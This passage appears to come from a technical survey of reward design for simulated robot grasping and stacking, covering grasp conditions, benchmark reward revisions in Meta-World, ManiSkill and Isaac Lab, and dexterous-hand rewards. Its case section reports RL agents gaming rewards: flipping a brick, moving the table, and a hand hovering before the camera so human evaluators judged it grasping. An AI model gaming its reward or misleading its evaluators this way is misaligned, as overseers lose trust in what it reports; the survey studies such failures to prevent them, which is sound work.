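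Requiring *no contact with the table* rules out tipping and dragging, whichever reference point is used for the height. robosuite has functions that test whether two objects are touching and list everything touching a given object. A designer can use the list to require that the cube touch only the gripper, which also rules out wedging it against a wall. This stricter rule doesn't suit stacking or crowded bins, where a properly held object may touch its neighbours.

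Some tasks end with the robot letting go, so the success condition can't require the robot to be holding the object. Grigorov and colleagues instead record whether the robot has carried the block, which means it gripped the block, raised it more than 3 cm above the target and kept it within 8 cm of the gripper. An open gripper near the target earns the placing bonus only after the robot has done this. Another version in their code omits this record and requires only that the gripper is open and the block is within 7 cm of the target horizontally and 6 cm vertically, so the robot can earn the bonus by pushing the block next to the target.

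The reward function sets the record but never clears it, so other code has to clear it at each reset. Otherwise, one successful carry would make the bonus available in later episodes.

### Matching conditions to exploits

No single grasp condition prevents every exploit, and each condition can make learning harder or reject a grasp the designer would accept. Stricter conditions make the robot train longer before it receives any lift reward.

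| Exploit | Condition that blocks it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the object to a low goal | Require a grasp, or a record of an earlier carry if the task ends with a release | The code has to store and reset the record |
| Tipping the object | Measure height from the lowest point, or forbid table contact | The code needs the object's shape and orientation, or reliable contact data |
| Wedging against a wall | Require contact on both pads and none with the wall | A held object may touch other things in a crowded scene |
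| Wedging against the palm | Require force on both pads | Some secure grasps use the palm or only one pad |
| Scooping | Limit the force direction | The right limit depends on friction, and hooking a handle from below fails |
| Pressing on top of the object | Require a small distance between gripper and object centres | Off-centre grasps on tall objects fail |
| Closing the fingers on nothing | Require contact between the fingers and the object | The robot needs touch sensors, and a light touch can still pass |
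| Throwing | Require a hold longer than the flight, or a slow-moving object | Success is rarer, and noisy speed readings can reject a good hold |
| Throwing to end the episode | Continue the episode and reward each step of holding | Each successful episode takes longer to simulate |
| Brushing an object that then sticks | Use physical grasping instead of automatic attachment | The robot has to learn a grip that friction can sustain |

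## Documented cases of gaming in simulated grasping and stacking

Tipping and throwing have both happened in practice. Popov and colleagues describe three ways their staged reward failed before they had a version that trained an arm to stack Lego bricks. Most other cases are recorded only in a line or two in a collection, often second- or third-hand, and some details have changed in the retelling.

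### The arm, the bricks and the reward

The simulated arm was a Jaco, with six joints in the arm and three in the fingers. It had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Duplo brick and put it on another. The policy observed the joints, both bricks, and the offset from each brick to the *pinch point*, where the fingertips would meet if the hand closed. The full staged reward at each step was:

| Situation | Reward per step |
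|---|---|
| Pinch point outside a box around the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as the hand gets closer |
| Pinch point inside that box | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the brick nears its place on the second one |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

Both gradual parts use 1 − tanh²(wd), where d is the distance and w is a constant. Squaring the tanh makes the curve flat at the target, whereas 1 − tanh(kd) is steepest there. The reward therefore barely rises over the last few millimetres of carrying, then jumps from 0.5 to 1.

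Anyone copying this reward should check the carrying term, because the final formula in the paper's appendix evidently misprints it. The formula uses the brick's distance to the hand, but the term's definition uses its distance to the second brick. As printed, the formula would reward the arm for keeping the brick centred in its fingers, wherever the brick was.

An arm that held the brick right beside its target position for the whole episode would collect at most 75 points (150 steps at 0.5). Popov and colleagues treat an average return above 100 as a sign that a policy stacks reliably, so a policy that only hovers would fall short of that threshold.

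### Four versions of the reward

Popov and colleagues compared the full reward with three simpler ones, training ten agents in each condition. They also tried starting some episodes with the brick already in the hand.

| What the reward covers | All episodes start with both bricks on the table | Some episodes start with the brick in the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | No progress | No progress |
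| Grasping and stacking | Learns to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learn the whole task |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learns to grasp much sooner, but not to stack | Better than with table starts alone |
| All three, plus the two distance terms | Learns the whole task | Learns faster and more reliably |

The reward for reaching helped the arm find the brick. But once the brick was in the air, every position gave 0.25 until the arm completed the stack, so nothing guided the arm towards the second brick. The full reward provided that guidance, and with it the arm learned the whole task in under 10 million steps, or less than 10 hours for 16 robots working in parallel. The full reward added distance terms for both reaching and carrying, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the carrying term. But the carrying term is the more likely cause of the improvement, since the arm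 could already grasp without either term.

In a final test from 1,000 random starts, trained policies grasped the brick in 99.2% of attempts, stacked a brick that began in the hand in 98.2%, and completed the whole task in 95.5%. The paper doesn't link the 95.5% to a particular reward or starting scheme, so it can't be attributed to the full staged reward.

In the experiment described in the first section, the arm didn't need staged rewards when episodes started along the path of a working controller. Training with the sparse reward took the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, while tests used the full 150. This method leaves no stage rewards to game, but it needs a controller or a person who can already do the task.

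### Three failures along the way

Popov and colleagues list their three failures in one sentence and show them in a video. They don't give the exact reward that led to each failure or say how many agents it affected.

One agent learned a grasp unsuitable for stacking. The reach and grasp rewards depended on the hand's position and the brick's height, so any hold that raised the brick earned the same reward. A finger underneath the brick, for example, would help lift it but then stop it from sitting on the second brick.

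Another agent would not stack because it would have lost the grasp reward before the stacking reward began. The bricks' size may explain this gap. A real Duplo brick is about 1.9 cm tall without its studs. If the simulated bricks were the same size, the underside of a stacked brick would be 1.9 cm above the table and its centre 2.9 cm, both below the 3 cm height that counted as a grasp. The arm would therefore lose the grasp reward near the end of its descent.

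If so, the published reward has the same dip, from nearly 0.5 to at most 0.125 per step. Measured from the underside, the dip covers the last 1.1 cm, or about two steps at 10 cm per second. By the earlier stalling calculation, an arm that usually succeeds loses little reward to the dip, but one that usually misses has good reason to keep holding.

A third agent flipped the brick instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues describe a height of 3 cm as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That assumption fails if the height is measured at a point on the brick that rises when the brick turns over.

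### How the flipped brick changed in the retelling

The paper attributes the flip to "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick", without naming the point. Irpan (2018) later identified it as the bottom face in an essay on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of such cases that Krakovna maintains, credits Irpan for its entry. Krakovna and colleagues added a condition in their 2020 account for DeepMind.

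| Account | What earned the reward | What the arm did |
|---|---|---|
| Popov and colleagues | A grasp, judged from the wrong point on the brick | Flipped the brick |
| Irpan | The height of the bottom face | Tipped the brick over |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | The bottom face being above a threshold | Flipped the brick |
| Krakovna and colleagues | The height of the bottom face "when it is not touching the block" | Flipped the brick |

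The bottom face is a plausible candidate because flipping a brick puts its underside on top, and the detail may come from the video. But it doesn't fit well with the published 3 cm threshold, since flipping a real Duplo brick raises its underside by only about 2.4 cm, including the studs it then rests on. The faulty reward may have used a lower threshold, or the simulated brick may have been larger.

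The extra condition in DeepMind's version does not appear in the paper, and its meaning is unclear. If "it" is the robot, the arm would get no reward for height while holding the brick, and flipping the brick would be one of the few ways to get any reward. Such a rule would be a much stranger mistake than a badly placed reference point. If "it" is the red brick and "the block" is the blue one, the condition only excludes height gained by resting one brick on the other.

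The flip came from a fault in one version of the reward, and Irpan mentions that the researchers got the task to work. DeepMind's account also leaves out this outcome, so a reader could easily conclude that the arm never learned to stack.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification, in which the red brick's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. The published stacking test checks only whether a point near the first brick's centre is inside a box just above the second brick. It doesn't check whether the hand has let go or which way up the brick is, so an upside-down brick could pass if the box is tall enough.

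### Moving the table instead of the block

In one case on Krakovna's list, a robot arm was supposed to slide a block to a target on a table but moved the table instead. The entry cites a 2018 bug report by Chopra about FetchPush-v0, a task in OpenAI's Gym. The arm was trained with Hindsight Experience Replay, a goal-relabelling method.

The list entry doesn't specify which reward variant the arm used, but it was probably sparse. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the Fetch pushing task, describes sparse yes-or-no rewards. According to OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, the default reward for the whole suite was −1 per step until the robot reached the goal and 0 once it had, though a dense variant was also available.

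According to Farama's *Push*, the documentation for later versions of the task, the block counts as delivered when it is within 5 cm of the target, with both positions measured in global coordinates. If the original version did the same, the exploit could have worked because the target stayed fixed in space while the table carried the block towards it. The dense variant's reward is the negative of the distance between block and target, so moving the table would have increased that reward too.

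Measuring the target's position relative to the table would not necessarily help. Irpan recounts a friend's story about a simulated arm that had to reach a point above a table. The point was defined relative to the table, which was not fixed in place. The arm learned to slam the table so hard that it fell over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm. Fixing the table in place would prevent both this and Chopra's case, where the block moved with the table and the target stayed still.

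### Forcing open a disabled gripper

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues with a robot arm and a small box. The experiment used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of controllers and keeps the ones that score well, to collect controllers that moved the box to as many different places as possible. With a working gripper, the algorithm found ways to push the box, grasp it and even launch it into a basket.

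The experimenters then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, which should have limited the arm to clumsy pushing. The algorithm still found a way to grasp the box. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, then swept the closed gripper across the table so fast that the impact forced the fingers apart and left the box held firmly between them. The arm could then carry the box to many more places.

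Krakovna's list includes this case as specification gaming, but it differs from the flipped brick because the search had no grasp reward to exploit, dense or sparse. The search scored the variety of box positions, and the arm did reach more of them. The mistake was in how the handicap was simulated, because the fingers could still give way when something hit them.

### Looking like a grasp

Some rewards come from a model trained on human judgements. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case from a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated hand had to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made the human evaluator think it was grasping.

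The behaviour doesn't require an intention to deceive, although the entry in Krakovna's list describes the hand as pretending to grasp in order to trick the evaluator. From a single camera, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. If people approve of both, training favours whichever is easier, and hovering is easier than grasping. A contact check like the one described in the previous section would have distinguished the two.

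A 2019 article by Singh describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward was the probability of success estimated by an image classifier trained on pictures of finished and unfinished attempts. The robot found an unusual arm movement for which the classifier gave a probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The training pictures had included no unfinished attempts of that kind.

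In a 2019 study by Le Paine and colleagues, an agent had to stack two blocks to keep one of them in contact with a sensor on a wall. Because of a bug, pressing the block against the sensor in a precise way kept the sensor active after contact ended. The agent learned to do this instead of stacking the blocks, although every human demonstrator had stacked them.

### A tossed pancake and a thrown hammer

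A simulated pancake-making robot from a 2018 Unity project learned to throw its pancake as high as it could. According to Krakovna's list, this maximised the pancake's time away from the ground. That suggests a dense reward for each moment off the ground, although the entry doesn't give the formula.

If that was the whole reward, the robot would earn the maximum by keeping the pancake in the pan until the episode ended. As with the thrown cube in the previous section, throwing would earn more than trying to balance the pancake only while the robot couldn't reliably keep it in the pan. The robot would then have found a poor local optimum, and more practice at balancing might have earned it more reward.

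Irpan heard a talk about a simulated hand that was meant to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The first reward depended only on how far the nail had gone in, and the hand punched it in without the hammer. The researchers added a reward for the missing stage, picking up the hammer, and the hand then picked it up and threw it at the nail. Nothing required the hand to be holding the hammer when the nail moved. Irpan presents this and the toppled table as second-hand stories and had not seen a video of either.

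### What a collection of anecdotes can show

One confirmed case is enough to show that a type of reward can go wrong in a particular way, but the listed cases don't show how often gaming happens. The cases also show that the problem isn't confined to dense rewards, since the arm that moved the table probably had a sparse reward and the hovering hand was trained to satisfy human judges.

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. They note that most surprises of this kind never appear in print, because researchers usually treat them as bugs to fix. The collection therefore favours entertaining failures, such as an arm that breaks open its own gripper, and misses many ordinary ones, such as an arm that hovers over a cube until time runs out.

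A copy of Krakovna's list with entries up to 2021 contains 62 cases, of which seven involve grasping, pushing, stacking or tossing objects. Many of the others come from video games. These counts depend on how many people work in each area and how many of them send in examples. The list also omits training runs without gaming, so it can't be used to calculate a rate or to conclude that gaming is rarer in manipulation than in video games.

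Irpan wrote in 2018 that "reward hacking is the exception" and that poor local optima are much more common, but this is one practitioner's judgement, not a count of cases. It is also hard to tell the two apart from a short description, as the pancake example shows.

Two 2026 papers discussed earlier come closer to providing usable evidence. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues present reward logs for the stalled charger robot, and Yang, Chen and colleagues report a test without a grasp gate. Neither paper reports how many runs went wrong.

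To measure how often gaming occurs, researchers would have to train many policies with the same reward, check each against an independent success condition, and watch those with a high return but a low success rate. Popov and colleagues used ten runs per condition, which would be too few to rule out a common problem. If none of ten independent runs showed gaming, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 runs, all without gaming.

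## How benchmark suites write and revise their rewards

Many researchers train on the grasping rewards that come with a benchmark suite and compare their success rates with published ones. The comparison is fair only if everyone trained on the same reward, but a suite's developers can change its reward code at any time. This happened with Meta-World, a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm. Its developers replaced all 50 rewards within two years, and later researchers measured how much the change affected results.

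### One script for 50 tasks

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, introduced the suite to test whether one policy can learn many tasks, from pressing a button to putting a puck on a shelf. The developers wrote the original reward, now called V1, for carrying an object over a wall to a goal. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, list its six steps:

1. Move the open gripper above the object.
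2. Lower the gripper.
3. Close the gripper once it is near enough, and record that this has happened.
4. Rise to a height that clears any wall.
5. Move above the goal.
6. Lower the object to the goal.

The developers adapted this script to the other tasks by removing the steps each one didn't need. In the reaching task, for example, they kept only the reward for moving towards the goal. Some of the resulting rewards worked reasonably well, but McLean and colleagues report that optimising others never produced a high success rate.

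A script also prescribes how to do the task. If step 4 stays in a task without a wall, the policy earns reward for taking a detour. The record in step 3 makes the reward depend on an earlier event, which the policy doesn't observe.

V1's rewards are also large, and their scale differs from task to task. In pick-and-place, the reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step at success.

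### Separate rewards built from soft conditions

The developers added new rewards, V2, to the public code in March 2021 and announced them later that year. The Meta-World team's launch notice explains that, with V1, they couldn't tell why an algorithm for learning many tasks had failed. Learning many tasks together might be hard, or the individual tasks might be too hard on their own. McLean and colleagues give four aims for V2:

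- PPO should reach a high success rate on every task within 20 million steps.
- The reward should not prescribe movements that the success condition doesn't require.
- Rewards should have similar scales across tasks.
- The reward should depend only on the current state.

PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The developers could add conditions to a task's reward until PPO learned it well enough, so this result isn't an independent test of the rewards. Yu and colleagues also trained SAC on each task separately, with three runs each, and it learned all 50 to some degree.

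V2 builds its rewards from *soft conditions*, which are scores between 0 and 1 for how nearly a condition holds. Most use a tolerance band, with a score of 1 inside the band and a long-tailed curve outside it:

score = 1/(1 + 9x²)

Here x is the distance beyond the band divided by a margin. The score is 0.31 at half the margin, 0.1 at the margin and 0.027 at twice the margin. Meta-World's curve therefore keeps much more of its signal far from the target than ManiSkill's default curve does.

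The margin is often based on the starting distance, so the reward curve scales with each episode. A 1 − tanh(kd) reward instead requires choosing one constant k for both long and short approaches.

### Combining conditions with the Hamacher product

When two conditions must both hold, V2 combines their scores a and b with the *Hamacher product*:

H(a, b) = ab/(a + b − ab)

| a | b | Ordinary product | Hamacher product |
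|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Hamacher product and the ordinary product are both zero if either score is zero. If one condition is fully met, both products equal the other condition's score. The Hamacher product is larger for scores between these extremes. When both scores are 0.1, doubling one of them adds 0.019 to the Hamacher product, nearly twice what it adds to the ordinary one. This strengthens the signal at the start of training, when all the scores are low.

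A fully met condition scores 1, so it doesn't change the product. A designer can therefore add a condition such as "stay away from the wall" without changing the reward where the arm is already clear of the wall. V2 uses a weighted sum for alternatives and for conditions that should each add to the reward separately. The developers then multiplied the rewards by 10, and they report that rewards of up to 10 per step worked significantly better than rewards of up to 1.

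### The pick-and-place reward in numbers

V2's pick-and-place reward uses two main scores. The *caging score* measures how well the gripper surrounds the object, combining the positions of the left and right finger pads with the gripper's alignment along the other two axes. Surrounding the object earns up to half the score. Closing the gripper earns the other half, but only once the first half is nearly complete, so closing the fingers above the object earns nothing.

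The *placing score* is a soft condition on the distance from the object to the goal, with a band of 5 cm. The reward is

R = H(caging, placing) + A·(1 + 5·placing),

where A is 1 if the gripper's centre is within 2 cm of the object, the object is at least about 1 cm up and the gripper reading is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Once the object is within 5 cm of the goal, a flat reward of 10 replaces the formula. For an object that starts 30 cm from its goal, the rewards are:

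| Situation | Placing score | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Open fingers around the object, still on the table | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Object gripped and just lifted | 0.14 | 1.83 |
| Object held 17.5 cm from the goal | 0.39 | 3.34 |
| Object held just over 5 cm from the goal | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| Object within 5 cm of the goal | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The figures for a held object assume a full caging score. Before the lift, the reward can't exceed the placing score, so a perfect approach earns at most 0.14 out of a possible 10 points. Lifting the object then multiplies the reward by more than ten. The reward keeps rising as the object nears the goal, and the final jump from 7 to 10 adds an incentive to complete the task.

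The arm doesn't have to grasp the object to earn the flat reward of 10. It can push or throw the object instead, and it earns the reward for as long as the object stays within 5 cm of the goal. The success condition doesn't require a grasp either, and it allows a distance of up to 7 cm. An arm that holds the object 6 cm from the goal succeeds at the task but earns less than 7 points per step.

V2's reward is meant to depend only on the current state, and it keeps no record of completed steps, but its margins still depend on where the object started. Suppose the arm holds an object 10 cm from the goal. The reward is 5.8 if the object started 30 cm from the goal and 4.84 if it started 20 cm away, even though the current scene is identical. This difference is small compared with the effect of V1's record, and it doesn't change what the arm should do.

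V2 still prescribes some movements. Its reward for carrying an object over a wall first guides the arm to a midpoint above the wall and then to the goal. Its reward for taking an object out of a hole uses a funnel-shaped surface to keep the gripper away from the sides.

### Why the size of a reward matters

Multiplying every reward in a task by 120 doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how well an algorithm learns, especially one that relies on a Q-function, as SAC does. Training a Q-function usually means reducing the squared error of its estimates.

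With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1,200 per step that continues indefinitely gives a discounted return of 120,000, and a reward of 10 per step gives 1,000. A 1% error in estimating these returns is 1,200 in the first case and 10 in the second. The squared errors are 1.44 million and 100, a ratio of 14,400 to 1.

This is most harmful when one network learns several tasks. If one task has returns of 120,000 and another has returns of 1,000, a small percentage error in the first task's estimates outweighs a large one in the second's. Training then mostly improves the estimates for the high-reward task. An optimiser that adjusts its step size can compensate for large rewards overall, but not for this imbalance between tasks.

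McLean and colleagues trained a multi-task version of SAC on ten Meta-World tasks with each set of rewards. V2 gave a much lower Q-function error and a higher success rate. They conclude that similar reward scales probably helped the Q-function. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, because V2 also changed the shape of every reward and removed the record of earlier steps. Training on V1 rewards divided by a constant for each task would separate the effect of scale from the other two.

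In their experiments on *meta-learning*, in which an agent trains on some tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones, MAML did about equally well with V1 and V2, but RL² did much worse with V1. The difference may come from how the two methods handle large rewards. MAML estimated future return with a simple linear model refitted to each batch of experience, which handles large rewards easily. RL²'s policy takes past rewards as an input, and the researchers had not rescaled them.

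Both results fit the explanation based on scale. If V1's main problem had been poorer guidance, MAML should have done worse with it too. But MAML had only modest success on new tasks with either version, so a difference would be hard to detect.

### What the switch did to published comparisons

Meta-World's developers announced the change from V1 to V2 in the launch notice, and Yu and colleagues published the new formulas in a 2021 update of their paper. McLean and colleagues nevertheless describe the change as undocumented and say the new rewards overwrote the old ones "at some point". The new rewards had been in the public code for months before the official launch, and the updated paper kept its original title. A later paper could therefore cite Meta-World and copy an earlier result without making clear which reward had produced it.

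To measure the effect, McLean and colleagues retrained several methods on both versions, with ten runs each and 50 test episodes per task. Among these methods, Soft Modularization learns how tasks should share parts of a network, PaCo combines shared and task-specific parameters, and MOORE trains several sub-networks to represent different information. The table gives success rates in percent. The published figures come from a 2024 paper by Hendawy and colleagues.

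| Method | 10 tasks, V1 | 10 tasks, V2 | 10 tasks, published | 50 tasks, V1 | 50 tasks, V2 | 50 tasks, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 88.7 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 72.9 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 85.4 | 18.6 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 61.0 |

The published results for Soft Modularization used V1 rewards, while those for PaCo and MOORE used V2. On ten tasks, MOORE therefore appeared to beat Soft Modularization by 17 percentage points. When both were trained on V2 rewards, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead, 84.9% to 83.2%. It also beat PaCo by 11 points, although PaCo was 14 points ahead in the published results.

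PaCo's drop from 73.6% to 26.2% is the largest effect of the reward version on ten tasks. Part of the drop may come from the training settings, which McLean and colleagues took from each method's original paper, so PaCo's were suited to V2. But Soft Modularization did better with V2 even though its settings were suited to V1, so the settings can't explain the whole pattern.

The reruns give conflicting results for MOORE on 50 tasks with V2, 65.3% in one table and 72.0% in another. The higher figure would put MOORE ahead of Soft Modularization, so the evidence against the published ranking is stronger for ten tasks than for 50.

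The researchers could not reproduce the published result for a fourth method, PCGrad. The original paper reported 90% on ten tasks, but the researchers obtained 70.5% with V1. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. If so, nobody can now check whether the method or the suite accounts for the roughly 20-point difference.

### ManiSkill's rewards

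ManiSkill's dense rewards vary greatly in complexity. The cabinet-door reward in an earlier version had 10 candidate terms, as Mu and colleagues note, and many constants. The rewards for cube tasks in ManiSkill3, the current version, have only two to four terms. They mostly convert each distance d to 1 − tanh(5d), give a fixed reward for success and divide the total by that amount.

The cube-picking task described earlier adds rewards for reaching, grasping, carrying and stopping, each worth up to 1, and sets the total to 5 on success. Until the arm is slow enough to succeed, the stopping term is at most 0.24, so success raises the total from at most 3.24 to 5, or from at most 0.65 to 1 after division by 5.

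A simpler example is the cube-pulling task in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pull_cube*. The gripper earns up to 1 point for approaching a spot just behind the cube, and up to 1 more for bringing the cube closer to its goal. The second reward applies only while the gripper is within 1 cm of that spot. Success earns 3, and the code divides the reward by 3. The 1 cm condition prevents the arm from earning the goal reward by knocking the cube away, but it also requires the arm to follow the cube closely all the way.

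The cube-stacking reward also has a maximum of 1 after division, but its intermediate values are not comparable with those of cube-picking. A reward of 0.65 is just short of success in cube-picking, while in stacking it falls in the gap between the rewards for holding the cube and for having it in place.

ManiSkill's test for whether one cube is on top of the other is also generous. It allows the centres to be 3.3 cm apart horizontally, although the edge of the lower cube is only 2 cm from its centre. An arm can therefore collect the reward for having the cube in place while holding it with its centre past that edge, where it would fall if released. This wouldn't count as a finished stack, because success requires the cube to be released and nearly motionless, but letting go is riskier than the reward for that stage indicates.

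The picking and stacking tasks both have a limit of 50 steps. The training script determines whether an episode also ends at success. If it does, two steps just short of success in cube-picking can together earn up to 1.3 points, more than the 1 point for success.

ManiSkill includes the result of its grasp check in the cube-picking policy's observations, which therefore indicate whether the carrying reward is active. On a real robot, that information has to come from a sensor or an estimate, and a comment in the code mentions testing whether the gripper can close fully.

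According to ManiSkill's *mani_skill* documentation, users can choose a normalised dense reward, the same reward without normalisation, a sparse reward or no reward. Not every task supports all four. For example, a task of fitting shapes into a board has no dense reward. The choice affects the type and scale of the reward but doesn't restore the reward code from an earlier release.

### Isaac Lab's weighted terms

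NVIDIA's robot-learning software, *Isaac Lab*, takes a more modular approach, dividing each environment into components called managers. Its *omni.isaac.lab.envs.mdp* documentation lists managers for observations, rewards, episode termination and the training curriculum, among others. A reward is a weighted sum of terms, so a user can change a weight or swap a term without rewriting the rest of the task.

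This makes the reward easy to revise, but readers can easily miss the changes. Two groups can use the same task with different weights, and a curriculum can change the weights during training. The reward's definition therefore includes all of its terms, weights and scheduled changes.

Isaac Lab Arena's *Environment Setup and Validation* describes a recent lifting task built in this way. The robot must lift an object to a randomly chosen target position, with dense rewards for reaching, grasping, lifting and matching the target pose. The minimum lifting height is 0.04, and an episode ends after 5 seconds or when the object falls. A training setting turns off the success condition, so an arm that reaches the target can keep collecting reward there. If success ended the episode, the arm might learn to stop just short of it to continue collecting reward.

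The lifting task in MotrixLab weights later stages more heavily. The reward for a perfect approach is only a twentieth of the lift reward, so a policy gains little by hovering beside the cube, but the estimated return changes sharply when the arm first learns to lift. Two further terms, with weights of 10 and 20, reward following the target.

The names of the two target terms are also a poor guide to their shapes. The "coarse" term uses a sigmoid centred on 30 cm, and the "fine" term uses a tanh curve with a scale of 40 cm. If the fine term has the same form as the approach term, it still gives 36% of its maximum at 30 cm, and moving a centimetre closer near the target raises its reward by about 0.5, out of a maximum of 20.

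### MuJoCo Playground and its new release

*MuJoCo Playground* (2025) introduced a suite that runs many simulations in parallel on a graphics processor, with tasks for walking robots, arms and hands. Its rewards have widely different scales. SLM Lab's *Playground Benchmark* lists the returns of PPO agents on the suite's manipulation tasks:

| Task | Return |
|---|---|
| Two arms handing over an object | 3.65 |
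| Panda arm picking up a cube, Cartesian version | 10.58 |
| Hand reorienting a cube | 74.68 |
| Panda arm picking up a cube, standard version | 4,586 |
| Panda arm opening a cabinet | 11,082 |

The returns on the two cube-picking tasks differ by a factor of more than 400, although both tasks use the same arm. Returns depend on the reward and the length of the episode as well as the agent's skill, so these figures can't be used to rank agents by skill. The difference in scale isn't a problem when a separate agent is trained on each task, but a single Q-function trained on all the tasks would face the same imbalance as with Meta-World's V1 rewards.

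Version 1.0 of *MuJoCo Playground* (Tabanpour, Howell and colleagues, 2026) moves the suite from the JAX programming framework to PyTorch and allows the same task code to run on simulated and real robots. It lists two small tabletop arms, a larger arm and a humanoid, but not the Panda arm used in the earlier cube-picking tasks, so results for the Panda tasks should be reported with the older release number.

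### Identifying the reward in a published result

Meta-World's launch notice advised users to install the latest code from GitHub and to rerun earlier methods instead of copying published curves. Rerunning is especially important for users who install the latest code, because the suite had no regular release schedule and two groups that installed it a few months apart could have trained on different code.

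McLean and colleagues kept both the V1 and V2 rewards in their release of Meta-World and chose not to write a third set. Users select one with the reward_func_version setting, which Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* explains. This setting is separate from the version in a task's name, so a current name such as "reach-v3" doesn't show which reward was used. In older papers, task names ending in "v1" or "v2" do indicate the matching reward.

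Other software can preserve a particular version by linking to a fixed release. EnvPool's *MetaWorld*, a faster implementation of the suite, follows Meta-World 3.0.0. EnvPool's *MuJoCo Playground* follows Playground 0.2.0 and fixes the version of the robot models. The models matter because moving a reference point on the gripper can change a distance reward even if its formula stays the same.

### The suites side by side

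The table compares at least one grasping or manipulation reward from each suite and includes robosuite's Lift for reference. It omits MuJoCo Playground because that suite's returns alone don't determine how its reward terms combine.

| Reward | How the terms combine | Range per step | Dependence on the past | End of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robosuite Lift | Sum | 0 to 1 | None | Time limit, continues after success |
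| Meta-World V1 pick-and-place | Sequence of six steps | Slightly below 0 to about 1,200 | Records that the gripper has closed | Time limit |
| Meta-World V2 pick-and-place | Hamacher product plus a gated bonus | 0 to 10 | Uses starting positions | Time limit, 500 steps in the original experiments |
| ManiSkill cube-picking | Sum with gates, replaced at success | 0 to 5, or 0 to 1 after division | None | 50-step limit, stopping at success depends on the script |
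| ManiSkill cube-stacking | Later stages replace earlier ones | 0 to 8, or 0 to 1 after division | None | 50-step limit, stopping at success depends on the script |
| Isaac Lab Arena lifting | Weighted sum | Depends on the weights | Depends on the chosen terms | 5 seconds or a dropped object, success condition off in training |

A designer who copies a reward formula from one of these suites also has to copy its rule for ending an episode, or check the incentives again. The reward scale also needs checking when several tasks share a network. Dividing each task's reward by its maximum makes the largest reward per step equal across tasks, but in a 50-step episode, a task that an arm can finish in 10 steps will still have a larger return than one that takes 40.

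## Grasp rewards for multi-fingered hands and varied objects

The midpoint between the fingertips of a two-finger gripper is enough to guide its grasp of a small cube, but a hand with four or five fingers has no equivalent point. Its palm can be right above a mug while the thumb and all the fingers are on the same side of the mug. The average position of its fingertips can match the object's centre while every finger is several centimetres from the surface.

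A hand also has many more ways to move than a gripper. *UniDexGrasp* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compares the 26 degrees of freedom of the Shadow Hand, a widely used five-fingered hand, with the 7 of a typical parallel gripper. Random movement often closes a gripper, because closing takes a single command, but it rarely closes five fingers together. A hand can also hold the same ball between thumb and forefinger, inside all five fingers or against its palm. The reward has to accept several of these grasps and work for thousands of differently shaped objects.

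Whether extra fingers help can depend on what the policy observes. *DexRepNet++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed fingers from a simulated five-fingered hand and trained a policy for each version. When policies observed the shape of the object's surface near each part of the hand, success on unseen objects rose from 65.4% with two fingers to 78.2% with three and 81.5% with four. When policies received only a summary of the object's overall shape, success fell from 51.1% with three fingers to 23.8% with four.

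### The reward from 2023

Many later rewards descend from UniDexGrasp, which trained a simulated Shadow Hand to pick up objects from over a hundred categories. It came in two versions, one that aims at a proposed hand pose and one that leaves the grasp free. Wan, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *UniDexGrasp++*, kept the free version:

r = −0.5·Σdᵢ + lift − 2D + bonus

Here dᵢ is the distance from fingertip i to the object, and D is the distance from the object to a target above the table. The lift term is 0.1·(1 + a), where a is the upward force the policy applies to the hand, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It applies only while the fingertips are close to the object and the object is still far from its target. The bonus, 1/(1 + 10D), applies only near the target. With five fingertips and a target 30 cm up, the rewards are:

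| Situation | Fingertips | Lift | Target and bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fingertip 20 cm from the object | −0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Each fingertip 5 cm away, no upward force | −0.125 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.625 |
| The same, with full upward force | −0.125 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.525 |
| Object held halfway up, no upward force | −0.125 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.325 |
| Object at the target | −0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0.875 |

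Unlike the height term in SAPIEN's tutorial, the lift term rewards the hand's upward force rather than the object's height, so an attempt to lift earns reward as soon as the fingers are near the object. Pulling up with full force earns 0.1 more than applying no force, as much as raising the object by 5 cm. The formula doesn't include a check for contact, but a hand that rises without the object soon loses this reward because its fingertips move away from the object.

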